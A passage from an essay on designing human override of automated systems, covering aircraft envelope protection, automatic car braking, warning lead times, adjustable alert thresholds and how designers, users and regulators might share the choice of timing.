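Airbus's training did not cover this effect. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that pilots would understand the aircraft's response better if they learned that the system can weaken their inputs, and recommended adding this to their training. Pilots also need notice when they reach a soft limit. Rogers pointed out that heavier controls were the only sign that the 777 was reaching 2.5 g, so a pilot could pass the limit without deciding to.

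The second requirement is time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful control as the ability to make informed choices within an adequate time, and say those choices must change what the system does. Suppose the car that brakes at the last moment, from 72 km/h at 8 m/s², is responding to a false alarm, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and press the accelerator. By then the car has slowed to 29 km/h and covered 21 of the 25 metres it needs to stop. The driver can override the system, but only after most of the braking has happened.

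If the system had started earlier and braked gently, at 3 m/s², the car would still be doing 56 km/h when the driver reacted, and the driver could cancel most of the braking. Intervening earlier gives the driver less undisturbed time but makes the override more useful. The same is true of warnings. Airbus's H160 helicopter warns its pilot five to seven seconds before a dangerous loss of lift would begin, which leaves the pilot time to choose how to avoid it.

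An override also matters more when the system is often wrong. Rogers called it "unconscionable" to make an airliner pull up automatically after a ground warning if the pilots can't cancel the maneuver, because such warnings have sounded at high altitude when the sensor detected another aircraft below. The F-16's ground-collision system avoids this objection by letting the pilot end the recovery at any time.

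The third requirement is that users can change the setting for next time. In Herrmann's example, an AI system in a factory warns that a pump is about to fail. The operator can reject this one warning, or raise the amount of pressure fluctuation that triggers a warning. Before keeping the new threshold, the operator can test it on old cases to see whether the system would still have caught the pumps that failed. Similarly, a navigation app could show a driver who asks for fewer alerts which of last year's useful alerts the new setting would have removed.

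Herrmann argues that an override should normally expire, so that nobody forgets to switch the system back on, and that the system should clearly show when it has taken over again. The speed-assistance switch works this way. But a driver who presses it at the start of every journey makes the same decision hundreds of times a year, and the car does not adapt. A better design might prompt the driver to say what was wrong. If the car misreads the sign on one road, the driver could correct that sign and keep the system on everywhere else.

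### Who should choose the lead time

The user knows how disruptive an interruption is and how much the trip matters. A user who picks the timing in advance has also consented to the intervention, which removes most of the worry about paternalism. But people make this choice before they know which dangers they will meet, and a setting that suits traffic jams may work poorly for collapsed bridges.

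Some timing settings also determine whether a warning works at all. In the braking example, the sharp warning had to come 55 metres before the edge. A driver who moves it to 40 metres to be interrupted less has only three-quarters of a second to react, and has in effect turned the warning off. Someone who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs the warning at 75 metres, and may not know that.

Designers can measure how well the sensors work and how much distance the car needs to stop, so they are the right people to calculate the latest moment when a warning is still useful. They are less suited to deciding how much earlier the warning should come, because their company may set the timing to protect itself rather than to serve the driver. It will tend to warn too early if it fears lawsuits over missed dangers, and too late if it fears annoying customers.

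The law has the strongest claim to set limits where other people are at risk, since they have not agreed to the user's settings. But requiring a particular warning can fail, as it has with speed assistance, because drivers who find the warning annoying switch it off. The FAA instead states what the pilot must still be able to do, and this approach may work better in other fields. A rule for cars could require that alerts come early enough for a slow-reacting driver to stop, and that the driver be able to cancel any braking the system starts by mistake.

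Designers, regulators, users and lawmakers can then share the decision. The designer calculates the deadline and publishes the assumptions behind it, and a regulator checks them. Users may always ask for earlier help. They may ask for later help, or none, if only they would be harmed and the system has told them what they would lose. Where others could be hurt, the law sets how late the help may come, and the user can still override the system when the observer is wrong.
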